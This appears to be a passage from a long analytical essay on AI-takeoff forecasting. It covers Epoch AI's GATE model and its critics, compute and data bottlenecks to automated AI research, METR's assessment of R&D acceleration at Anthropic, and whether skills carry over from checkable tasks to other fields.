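Companies may not underinvest in research. Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, points out that AI research also has harmful side effects that companies don't pay for, including biological hazards and political instability. Companies may also overspend in the short run to improve their chances of earning monopoly profits later. If this overspending is the stronger effect, a realistic wedge would speed up the model.

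### The three additions together

Potlogea and Ho ran GATE with a wedge of 10, no movement of labour, and investors who saw a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks. With these frictions, world output grew by 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, compared with 20% or more in the default model. East Asian economies grew at about 12% a year at their twentieth-century peak. Growth in the modified model still became explosive around the point of full automation.

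Growth is reported only for the R&D wedge, investor uncertainty and labour reallocation combined, so the exact contribution of each to the slowdown is unknown. The R&D wedge alone barely changes initial investment, while the wedge and investor uncertainty together reduce it from 24% of world output to about 15%. Since labour reallocation typically has modest effects, investor uncertainty appears to cause most of the slowdown. The wedge probably has little effect partly because it applies only to research, while much of the investment goes to chips, factories and data centres.

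The settings also help explain why explosive growth still occurs despite the frictions. Investors become certain of full automation as soon as AI passes 30% of tasks. By the 40% mark, the economy has fewer chips because of their earlier caution, but that caution no longer restrains new spending. The labour friction also disappears once AI can do every task. Near full automation, only the R&D wedge still slows growth, and its effect is weak. Keeping investors doubtful for longer would be a harder test of whether explosive growth persists.

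These figures compare economies at the same level of automation, not on the same date. Lower investment should make economies reach each level later and lengthen the capabilities takeoff, but the growth rates don't show by how many years. Small differences between versions may also be unreliable. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* says GATE has more than forty parameters and a clunky solution method, and warns that the additions can make the simulation especially unstable.

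### Omissions that make GATE too slow

GATE holds technology outside AI constant. In the model, AI can supply more labour and improve its own hardware and software, but it can't discover a better battery or a cheaper way to build houses. *GATE* acknowledges that this might make its estimates of growth much too conservative. The model omits such discoveries partly because, under many settings, they would make growth accelerate without limit, and the planner's method of adding up future consumption would then be hard to apply.

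It is unclear how much this matters during takeoff. In Korinek and colleagues' model, AI speeds up the discovery of new ideas, but this adds less than 1% to labour productivity by 2030, even in the extreme scenario, because research still depends on physical tasks. They think this estimate is probably a lower bound, because they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation.

GATE also has no tasks beyond human ability. Once AI can do every existing task, the planner has little reason to train it further, and training compute falls to zero. Real companies would probably keep training if a better system could do valuable work that no person can. Epoch AI warns that the model is likely to make poor predictions near and after full automation. GATE is therefore of little use for estimating the time from full automation to superintelligence.

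Before that point, the economy limits how fast software can improve, because research is funded from output. Potlogea and Ho calculate that software efficiency could rise by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew at an absurd rate, such as more than 1,000% a year. GATE therefore can't represent a takeoff in which software improves rapidly while the rest of the economy hardly changes.

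### Critics on both sides

Golub's review was favourable. He called GATE an impressive achievement and recommended publication, but described its assumptions about adjustment costs, and about what different AI systems cost, as controversial. Adjustment costs are the extra expense of building something quickly. For chips, *GATE* gives the total cost as

*I*_Q = *Q*/(χ*aH*) × [(*aI*_q*H*/*Q* + 1)^χ − 1]

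where *I*_q is what the new chips would cost without any hurry, *Q* is the existing stock of compute, *H* is hardware efficiency, *a* is a timescale of two years and χ sets how steeply costs rise. With the default χ of 4, adding half the existing stock in a year costs 3.75 times the normal price, and adding the whole of it costs ten times. If χ were 2, the value GATE uses for ordinary machines and buildings, adding the whole stock would cost only twice the normal price. The case for 4 is that chip supply chains are harder to expand than most, which supports a higher number but not any particular one.

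Golub also wanted a better explanation of the formula for ordinary capital, which doesn't match its documentation. According to the documentation, investing the value of the entire capital stock in one year loses around 70% of the money to adjustment costs, but the formula implies a loss of about 27%.

He was also concerned that ρ never changes. AI that now makes experienced staff more valuable by doing routine work might later supervise or replace them, and he thought many of the model's qualitative predictions might not hold if ρ varied over time. He wanted more discussion, too, of new tasks that might appear as AI takes over old ones, such as taking part in trials of drugs that AI has developed. If people have to do those tasks, full automation is further away.

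In *Comments from Ryan*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected instead that GATE was too conservative. Even the website's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his own median takeoff. He thought GATE's assumptions amounted to ignoring superhuman performance, whether in speed or quality. He couldn't see how the model accounted for AI becoming better at research as it improved, or for AI changing how quickly people can build chip factories. The model also didn't separate compute for experiments from compute for training and running AI, though he believed companies spent more on experiments.

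Greenblatt suspected that no choice of parameters would make GATE match his views. If so, these omissions are part of the model's structure. He was unsure because he had spent only about three hours on the review and had trouble with the website. He thought GATE was probably better than earlier models at showing how revenue from automation pays for more chip factories.

Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, economists outside Epoch AI, found GATE's default much too fast. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, they put the chance of 23% world growth in 2027 at around one in a thousand. Fradkin doubted that anyone could expand the housing stock or speed up clinical trials so quickly. They also thought the GATE paper hardly justified the curve that turns compute into automation, and they questioned its use of a single substitution parameter, ρ, for every pair of tasks. Benzell said he wouldn't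 know how to begin estimating how well trimming hedges can substitute for driving a bus.

Potlogea and Ho take some reassurance from GATE being criticized as both too fast and too slow. This is weak evidence that its pace is about right, because the critics are mostly discussing different things. Fradkin describes how slowly houses and hospitals change, which bears on the impact takeoff. Greenblatt describes AI research, which drives the capabilities takeoff. GATE's impact takeoff could easily be too fast while its capabilities takeoff is too slow.

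### Does adding bottlenecks force the result?

Potlogea and Ho worry that the more bottlenecks they add to lower the model's predicted growth, the more they may be forcing it to produce the result they want. This is one reason the additions are off by default. The worry is justified, because a modeller who keeps adding bottlenecks until growth returns to 3% has only built the expectation of normal growth into the model.

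Epoch AI's modified version of GATE still grows 12% a year, four times the recent world average, when AI can do 40% of tasks. Its assumption that no worker ever changes tasks is a deliberate extreme, not a value chosen to hit a target. But Epoch AI offers no evidence for a wedge of 10, or for investors who see a 50% chance that automation stops at 30%, so the 12% figure is best read as the result of a stress test. All three additions were meant to slow growth, and Epoch AI added nothing to represent better technology outside AI or superhuman ability.

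The additions also leave out regulatory, legal and social obstacles, the frictions that many people would think of first. *On not feeling the AGI* objects that GATE ignores these obstacles, which matter most for anyone who wants to know what to expect if there is no takeoff. Leaving them out to avoid forcing the result would also bias the model, towards a faster takeoff.

A friction is easier to defend if it helps explain something besides the growth forecast, such as current investment, which people can observe. Epoch AI's starting values imply that at the beginning of 2025 the world was spending about $300 billion a year on AI chips and on hardware and software research. Even with the wedge and investor uncertainty, GATE's planner spends more than 50 times as much. Either investors are spending far too little, or the model omits something they can see.

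Potlogea and Ho think it may be some of both. They suggest that investors might expect regulation or special taxes on unusually high profits, or might not know how much it will cost to automate physical work. They can't identify the main cause, but it matters for takeoff. If investors hold back because they doubt that full automation is possible, spending would surge once they saw they were wrong, and takeoff would start late but move fast. If they instead expect regulators to keep AI out of many occupations, better AI alone would not increase spending.

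## Experiments and training runs that take time

Ryan Greenblatt objects that GATE doesn't separate experiments from other uses of compute. Researchers at AI companies think of ideas and write code to test them, but the tests run on chips. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no more chips, it would have far more ideas than it could test.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes three uses of compute that can each delay progress: running experiments, running AI systems that do research, and training the next model. All three draw on the same stock of chips, so a company that runs more AI researchers has less compute for testing their ideas, unless it buys more chips or serves fewer customers.

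### The ceiling on research with fixed compute

Economists often represent this kind of bottleneck with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. With equal weights on experiment compute *K* and research labour *L*, research output is

*Y* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

All three quantities start at 1, and ρ is the substitution parameter. Suppose compute stays at 1 while labour grows without limit. If ρ is negative, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero, and output approaches

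*Y*_max = (½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(−1/ρ)

Output then cannot exceed 2 times its starting level if ρ is −1, 4 times if it is −0.5, or 32 times if it is −0.2. If ρ is zero, the function becomes *Y* = √(*KL*), and output has no ceiling.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 32 |
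| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No limit |

Ten times the labour raises output to between 1.8 and 3.2 times its starting level, whichever of these values is right. The early effects of AI on research are therefore weak evidence of where the ceiling is. At −0.2 the ceiling hardly matters in practice, because even a millionfold increase in labour would raise output to only about 24 times its starting level.

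The equal weights are also an assumption. If compute has weight *a*, the ceiling is *a*^(1/ρ). With ρ at −0.5, the ceiling is 11 for a weight of 0.3 and 2 for a weight of 0.7.

The ceiling limits how fast research goes, but not how far it can eventually get. A company at a ceiling of 4 still does four years' worth of research in a year, though later ideas may be harder to find. The ceiling also rises in proportion to the company's compute. If ρ is well below zero, the pace of takeoff ends up depending on how quickly developers can get more chips.

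### What developers' data show about substitution

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well research labour can replace compute. They fitted two versions of the CES function to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In the first version, compute and labour came out as substitutes, so plentiful AI labour could make up for scarce compute. In the second, which accounted for the size of the most advanced models, they came out as complements, so a shortage of compute would hold research back.

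The difference depends on how much compute a useful experiment needs. Suppose a company has 100 times as many chips as it did a few years ago, and the largest training run has also grown by a factor of 100. If small experiments are as informative as they used to be, the company can run 100 times as many. But if an idea has to work at close to full scale before anyone can trust it, each test needs 100 times as much compute, and the company can run no more of them than before.

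*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also treats the compute needs of experiments as decisive. It concludes that, on the limited data available, software progress could not keep accelerating by itself if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow, but it is unclear whether they do.

More years of the same data might settle which version fits better, but even a precise estimate of ρ would have to hold far outside the conditions that produced it. Between 2014 and 2024, people did nearly all the research at these companies, and both staff and computing power were growing. None of the four companies ever had a thousand times more researchers with the same number of chips. Developers with abundant AI labour might also switch to research that needs less compute.

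*the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* says that experts "disagree wildly" about whether such bottlenecks would block the feedback loop, and calls for experiments to find out. For example, a company could give similar teams different compute budgets and compare their progress. This would directly measure how well labour substitutes for compute, although no company could test a thousandfold increase in human labour.

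Some recent models leave out this bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) works out when AI labour can replace human labour well enough for progress to keep accelerating. As the paper notes, it can't identify the conditions under which a shortage of compute for experiments or training would prevent this. Its conditions for an explosion are therefore best read as necessary but not sufficient, since a company could meet them all and still run short of chips.

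### Two repairs to the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project has corrected two omissions of this kind, which gives some idea of how much each mattered. The first correction, adding experiment compute in December 2025, made the project's median date for full coding automation about a year later. The total shift was roughly three to five years, most of which came from better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research.

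In the new model, further improvements in coding help less and less, because the company eventually lacks the compute to run everything its AI can program. The fastest simulated takeoffs therefore usually come from rapid gains in research taste. Experiment compute limits how many tests the company can run, but not how much it learns from each one.

The second fix was the simulated training run that the project added in August 2026, so that a new algorithm improves the AI only after a delay. This delay matters most in a fast takeoff, as a simple example with invented numbers shows.

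Suppose takeoff consists of ten generations of AI. The research for the first takes 12 months, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before, because better AI is doing the work. All ten take just under 24 months. Now add a two-month training run to each generation, during which research stops. The total rises to 44 months, but the delay falls very unevenly:

| Generations | Without training runs | With training runs |
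|---|---|---|
| First five | 23 months | 33 months |
| Last five | 3 weeks | 11 months |

Adding a fixed delay lengthens the first half of takeoff by less than 50%, but makes the second half take about 15 times as long. This is because the delay adds little to research that takes a year, but makes up most of the total time once research takes days.

The example exaggerates the delay, because research wouldn't stop during a training run. A developer could also sometimes improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch. The AI Futures Project found a smaller effect in the same direction, with very fast takeoffs becoming less likely. Simulating the training run also lets users ask what would happen if a policy reduced the compute available for AI development.

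### Steps that nobody can speed up

The modellers knew how to describe the retraining delay once they noticed it, but there may be other delays they have not noticed. Real AI research has many more steps than any of these models includes, and some have to happen in order. For example, a team may need the result of one long experiment before it can design the next, and a larger team would have to wait just as long.

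The CES function doesn't represent such steps well, because in it a company can always raise the ceiling by buying more compute. A better guide is the share of a project's time that nobody can shorten. If a 100-day research project includes ten days of waiting that neither more labour nor more chips would shorten, it can never go more than ten times as fast. If it includes only one such day, the limit is 100 times.

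Brendan Halstead allowed for unknown steps of this kind in his August 2026 forecast. In a quarter of his simulations, he required the time from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI to be at least six months. This removes a quarter of the takeoffs shorter than six months and doesn't change the longer ones. If 20% of the simulations had been that short, for example, 15% would remain.

The six months and the 25% are both guesses. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that there is no direct evidence on how much time-intensive processes could slow progress. Halstead's method is still better than making research less productive throughout, which would also have slowed long takeoffs, where a few extra weeks of waiting hardly matter.

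### METR's study of Anthropic

Until late 2026, outsiders had little evidence about how these bottlenecks were affecting a leading developer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed study so far. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on model performance, training compute and staffing, reviewing employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees.

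According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR doesn't accept payment for its work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

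The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

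That interval understates the uncertainty because it reflects only one way of analysing the data. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Lorica notes that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than competitors' models.

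Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues used this figure for their November forecast.

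The 80% figure is much less certain than the doubling. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a larger part in late 2025. Its reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI by October 2026 are redacted, so outsiders can't check them. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that this analysis was redacted too.

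### How much faster the researchers would have to be

To double a company's overall progress, AI has to speed up its researchers by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but didn't take part in the study or see the unredacted version.

Part of the growth in effective compute comes from larger training runs, which AI researchers don't speed up. Software therefore has to improve more than twice as fast to double that growth, and Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Software research also needs compute for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and compute stays on its old trend, research output rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase by a factor of four to nine to achieve that speedup.

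Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers have to keep getting faster to maintain the new pace. Taking this into account, Cotra arrives at an increase of about ten times in researchers' speed, as if each had ten days to work for every day that passed outside. Hiring ten times as many employees would not have the same effect, because they would get in each other's way.

Cotra's square root is the CES function with ρ at zero, which puts no ceiling on how much added labour can increase software progress. A lower ρ means a stronger bottleneck. With ρ at −0.5, doubling software progress would take about six times the labour, and tripling it would take about 42 times. With ρ at −1, no finite amount of labour would quite double it. If METR is right that progress has doubled, either AI labour is a better substitute for compute than a ρ of −1 implies, or Anthropic's researchers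 also had more compute to work with.

### Did extra experiment compute do some of the work?

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to think that Anthropic's researchers did have more compute. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) observes that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute. He thinks experiment compute very likely grew faster than before, because a company has good reason to give its researchers more compute when they become more productive.

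His second article makes the argument with a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Doubling experiment compute multiplies the rate of software progress by 2^0.45, or about 1.37. Tadepalli reports that in Greenblatt's full model, the doubling makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, without any help from AI. Anthropic's acceleration also requires much less help from AI if experiment compute rises along with labour. Making software progress 2.5 times as fast would take about 5.3 times the labour if compute stayed on its old trend, but only 2.5 times the labour if compute also rose by a factor of 2.5.

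Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, concludes that accounting for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. This roughly follows from the exponents, because if labour and compute rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of their combined effect, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. By the same simple arithmetic as before, AI alone would then be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 1.7 on METR's guess.

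Tadepalli infers the extra compute from what a sensible company would do, and has no figures showing that Anthropic did it. The argument works best if Anthropic could get more compute at the same price. If it had to take chips from training or paying customers, each additional chip would cost it more, so it would have increased experiment compute by less than AI had increased labour, and AI's share would be larger.

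Tadepalli also doubts that Anthropic's researchers have become as productive as Cotra's calculation requires. In informal Slack polls, staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times as fast at their own work, but METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. Greenblatt had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey that reported a fourfold productivity gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises the questions of what staff were asked and how long they spent answering.

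Tadepalli tests these claims by asking what people would give up to keep their AI. In Greenblatt's formula, making each researcher seven times as fast multiplies software progress by 7^0.55, or about 2.9. Losing 91% of experiment compute would divide it by about the same factor. Researchers who really were seven times as fast should prefer losing 91% of their compute, or 98% of their colleagues, to losing frontier AI, but Tadepalli suspects that few would.

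OpenAI has asked its researchers a similar question. The median researcher estimated they would give up 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, one of the company's older models. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speedup of only about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

But the alternative in OpenAI's question was an older AI model, so the answers leave out whatever help GPT-5.2 was already giving. They also come from a different company. Tadepalli expects the true speedup to be slightly higher than 1.3.

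METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) makes a similar comparison without relying on people's opinions. METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both Anthropic models. Each participant had eight hours of working time to speed up the same program for fine-tuning a model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

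This is more than the OpenAI survey suggests but far less than seven or twelve. It also measures only the gain from one model to another. The pilot covered one task with a clear measure of success, which is the kind of work AI does best. By Greenblatt's formula, making all research labour 1.8 times as fast would make software progress about 1.4 times as fast with compute unchanged.

One could reply to Tadepalli that AI's contribution includes the extra compute. If Anthropic ran more experiments only because AI had made its researchers more productive, without AI it would have had neither the labour nor the additional experiments. METR's 80% might then be roughly right as an estimate of how much slower Anthropic would be without AI.

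For predicting takeoff, though, it matters which input produced the acceleration. AI labour can keep growing as models improve, but a company has a limited number of existing chips to move from other uses to experiments. If a developer uses a fifth of its compute for experiments, it can increase that amount at most fivefold without buying more. In Greenblatt's formula, this would about double software progress, once, and would leave no chips for training, serving customers or running the AI researchers. Further acceleration would have to come from labour, better algorithms or new chips.

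Forecasts that start from the speedup also depend on its cause. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations in which AI made progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026, and in those the median date for Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. If AI's contribution were closer to 1.4 times, the same method would select simulations with less automation by then, and would probably give a later date.

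Figures on Anthropic's experiment compute over the past two years would do much to settle the dispute. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic, proposes that developers publish how they allocate compute, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. Regular snapshots would show whether experiment compute has grown faster than before, which a single one can't.

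## Data and practice outside AI research

AI companies also need data and tasks to train their systems on. Language models first learn from text that people have written. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. This requires training environments, which are collections of tasks with the tools to do them and a way of scoring the results. Software can score a programming task in seconds by running the code, but a legal strategy or a sales campaign may take months to succeed or fail, and even then experts may disagree about why.

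### How the models treat data

The Full Takeoff Model has no input for data or training environments. Neither does GATE, although Epoch AI's *AI 2030* discusses data availability as a potential obstacle to AI's growth. The AI Futures Model assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms, so if AI makes algorithms improve ten times as fast, data also improves ten times as fast. This is plausible for programming exercises, which AI can write and check by the thousand, but much less plausible for records of how five-year construction projects turned out.

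In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson suggested replacing the distance in his model with a "FLOP-data gap", which developers could cross with more compute or with more and better data and environments. Takeoff would then be slower than he predicted if data grew slowly, and faster if it grew quickly. He expected investment and automation to increase the supply of data, as they do for compute. But unlike compute, high-quality data was not already doubling every one to three years.

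A simple version of this idea, with invented weights, gives data and compute equal importance:

takeoff time ≈ distance ÷ (½ × growth of effective compute + ½ × growth of data)

Suppose the distance is four orders of magnitude and effective compute grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, as in Davidson's rough estimate. If data grows at the same rate, takeoff lasts eight years, as before. The table shows how long takeoff lasts at other rates of data growth. Its last column assumes instead that neither input can make up for a shortage of the other, so the slower-growing one determines how long takeoff lasts.

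| Growth of data, in orders of magnitude a year | Compute and data can replace each other | Neither can replace the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (doubling every three years) | 13 years | 40 years |
| 0.5 | 8 years | 8 years |
| 1.5 | 4 years | 8 years |

The direction of the error therefore depends on both how quickly data grows and whether compute and data can replace each other. If they can, leaving data out could make the predicted takeoff either too fast or too slow. If they can't, extra data doesn't help, and leaving data out can only make the prediction too fast.

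Davidson's model allows for slow feedback indirectly, as a greater need for compute. AI might learn 20% of cognitive tasks by practising on problems that take seconds of thought, but need problems that take months of thought to learn the rest. Davidson would then put the compute gap between the two at more than five orders of magnitude, because a month is over 100,000 times as long as ten seconds. With enough chips, a developer can run thousands of long problems side by side, and faster chips shorten each one, but more or faster chips don't shorten a month spent waiting for a customer to decide.

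### Lifland's allowance for data

When Eli Lifland and his colleagues released the AI Futures Model in December 2025, the model gave a median date of late 2030 for Automated Coder with his settings, but his own median was mid 2032. He attributed the difference mainly to data bottlenecks and unknown mistakes in the model, without saying how much each contributed. He thought data could hold progress back either more or less than the model assumed, but guessed that modelling it would lengthen timelines "a bit", at least where developers can't fully rely on synthetic (AI-generated) data.

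Data therefore accounts for an unknown part of about a year and a half. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's median then moved roughly as far in the other direction within three months. He kept the allowance for data in the August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and still gave no separate figure for it.

All of this concerns software engineering, where practice takes few resources and can be scored quickly. A shortage of data would probably matter more in the later stages of a takeoff.

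### From AI research to every other field

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. Most of their methods extrapolate measures of AI research, such as research taste or the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles, and predict only when Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive. To get from there to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, they rely on the AI Futures Model, which treats general expertise as further progress on the same scale as research ability. Users can set how much further, in multiples of the gap between a median and a top researcher. The modellers called this conversion from research ability to general ability very rough when they released the model.

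Lengthening the distance between milestones is a poor way to model a shortage of data. Suppose human researchers would need ten years to get from Superhuman AI Researcher to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, and AI researchers are 20 times as fast. The step takes six months, and doubling the distance adds only another six. But if one essential field requires two years of new data, the step takes at least two years however fast the research is. A user could reproduce that wait by setting the distance to 40 years of human research, but the modeled time would fall below two years as soon as the AI researchers got faster.

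Tadepalli objects that people with longer timelines usually dispute exactly this step, arguing that it depends on things outside AI research, such as collecting data in other fields. METR's study of Anthropic concerns only AI research, so it gives people who expect AI to stall before it reaches general expertise no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible for "fuzzy" tasks, but says he hasn't thought about it enough to join the debate. His point is about how long the step takes, so the study can still affect the expected date of Top-Expert-Dominating AI, because a step that starts earlier also ends earlier if its length is unchanged.

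The step from doing all AI research to matching top experts in everything might be long. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D* points out that AI might be able to do all AI research while remaining worse than people in other ways, such as vision. It would have to overcome every such weakness to match top experts across the board. Many tasks also depend on detailed experience that AI wouldn't have by default, such as that of engineers deep in the supply chain for computing hardware. If those engineers haven't written down what they know, AI can't learn it by reading.

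Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, describes a forecasting method that accounts for such differences. It starts from the capabilities and resources of the human brain, the training data available in each field and the cost of getting a reward signal, instead of extrapolating from what AI can already do. By that standard, AI research looks unusually easy to automate, because developers own the records of past experiments and can run new ones on their own chips.

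In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) uses a similar observation to argue for rapid progress. AI companies mostly care whether a new method makes training more efficient or models smarter, which they can test, so he expects AI to excel at AI research as it has at mathematics. He thinks AI is at most a couple of years from matching the best human AI researchers. He expects automated research to then make so much progress in a single year that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030. But if AI research is easy to automate because its results are easy to score, success there is a poor guide to fields where results are harder to score, and Patel's prediction about those fields needs separate support.

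Lambert accepts much of the first half of Patel's argument in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026). He expects models to be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large numbers of AI chips, which would make experiments far easier. He doesn't expect this to make the models "dramatically different in nature". Narayanan questions whether even research is easy to score, because people can see a researcher's output immediately but can judge only in retrospect whether it was progress. He expects AI to take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving people with the essential work between those tasks, which is hard to formalise.

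### Ways around a shortage of data

Developers could use AI to generate training data and build environments, but how well this works depends on how well they can simulate the task. *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Figure, a robotics company that collected years' worth of simulated walking data in a few hours. When Figure transferred the trained model to a real robot, the robot walked without further changes to the model. The method works less well for many other tasks, a problem Lee calls the "sim-to-real gap". Engineers know the physics of walking well enough to simulate it, but to simulate a jury they would need to know how jurors respond to arguments, which is much of what they want the AI to learn.

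AI could also learn from the work it does for customers. Daniel Kokotajlo suggested in December 2025 that learning from every deployed copy at once might make up for the large amount of data AI needs to learn each skill. A million copies working for one day would together gain about 2,700 years of experience. But they could not learn in that day how a year-long project turns out. Employers would also have to adopt the AI before it could learn this way.

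A third possibility is AI that needs less data. People become experts with far less practice than AI systems usually get, so there seems to be plenty of room to improve. *Teaching AI to Venture into Uncharted Chemical Territory* (Wanjek, 2026) describes a small advance of this kind. Tasuku Sugiura and Teruyasu Mizoguchi at the University of Tokyo used existing models to identify the important features of a material, such as the arrangement of its atoms. They then trained a simpler model to predict the property they wanted from those features. This gave more reliable predictions for unfamiliar materials than training one model to do both.

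Developers can measure data efficiency in their own experiments, without waiting for results from a hospital or a court. A Superhuman AI Researcher should therefore be able to improve it quickly. If better data efficiency is enough to produce general expertise, faster AI research shortens the step Tadepalli has in mind, and METR's findings matter more than he suggests.

AI might already learn quickly by then. AI research constantly presents new problems, so AI that could replace the best researchers would probably have to match people at most basic mental skills, including learning from few examples. It could then learn other jobs much as a new employee does. The AI Futures Model's definition of Top-Expert-Dominating AI allows the AI three months and the resources of a large technology company to prepare before it takes on remote jobs. The need for experience wouldn't delay the milestone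 if the AI could gather that experience in those three months.

Kokotajlo, however, thought AI might automate nearly all AI research without learning as efficiently as people. He thought training it in far more varied environments, including much longer tasks, might be enough. A Superhuman AI Researcher could then arrive without being able to learn other jobs quickly. He expected breakthroughs in learning to follow soon after research accelerated, but that is a prediction about what the research will discover.

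### Does training on checkable tasks carry over?

If skills carried over completely from checkable tasks, AI should have improved about as much at law and sales as at programming. Lee observes that the large gains of the past year were in programming, mathematics and cybersecurity. AI doesn't seem close to transforming the work of lawyers, architects, salespeople or professors, and he doesn't expect massive disruption in 2027 or 2028 outside the fields it has already changed. This is only indirect evidence about AI's ability, because adoption also takes time.

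Mathematics is a better comparison because it includes both checkable and hard-to-check work. According to Patel, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the field's most famous open problems, in 88 hours and produced hundreds of other important results. He concedes that AI has made more progress on work with clear checks, such as finding counterexamples, than on developing new theories. He quotes Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. Patel replies that AI solved the prize problem without those abilities. This result suggests that checkable skills are more powerful than people expected, but it isn't evidence that they carry over to asking good questions.

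*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports preliminary results from P-Zero Research that put Anthropic's Opus 5 level with expert humans at research taste, an apparently subjective skill. But the tasks had verifiable outcomes, so the results may not apply to choices that nobody can score. Narayanan reports finding limits in the creativity and judgement of AI agents doing open-ended research, though he thinks developers might overcome these soon.

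Narayanan gives more weight to what happened in software engineering. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. It is unclear whether users are better off. This suggests that AI that can do the checkable part of a job can't necessarily do the rest, although companies may still be learning how to use the tools.

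Skills don't always carry over even between checkable fields. In 2025, AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Around the end of that year, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was rated only 1033 on one chess leaderboard for language models, where an ordinary club player would be rated about 1500. Google could probably have trained it to play well, but if every field needs its own training, the number of fields matters.

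More training on checkable tasks has not always led to sudden jumps in performance on them either. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that much more reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress that year. Instead, progress was about 50% faster than before, with the length of software tasks that AI could complete doubling about every 135 days, compared with 210 historically. Progress has accelerated since, but METR's evidence for that comes from well-specified tasks, so we can infer little from it about other tasks.

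### Drug trials

Drug development shows which delays better reasoning could remove. Researchers look for a promising molecule, test it in the laboratory and in animals, and then try it on people. They usually check its safety in a small group first, then give it to hundreds or thousands of patients to find out whether it works. Most drugs that reach human trials fail.

Better reasoning could speed up the search for molecules, the design of trials and the analysis of results. It could also help researchers choose drugs that are more likely to work. Suppose one in ten drugs succeeds and each takes six years to test. If AI raised the success rate to one in three, the same number of trials would produce more than three times as many useful drugs, but each would still take six years to test.

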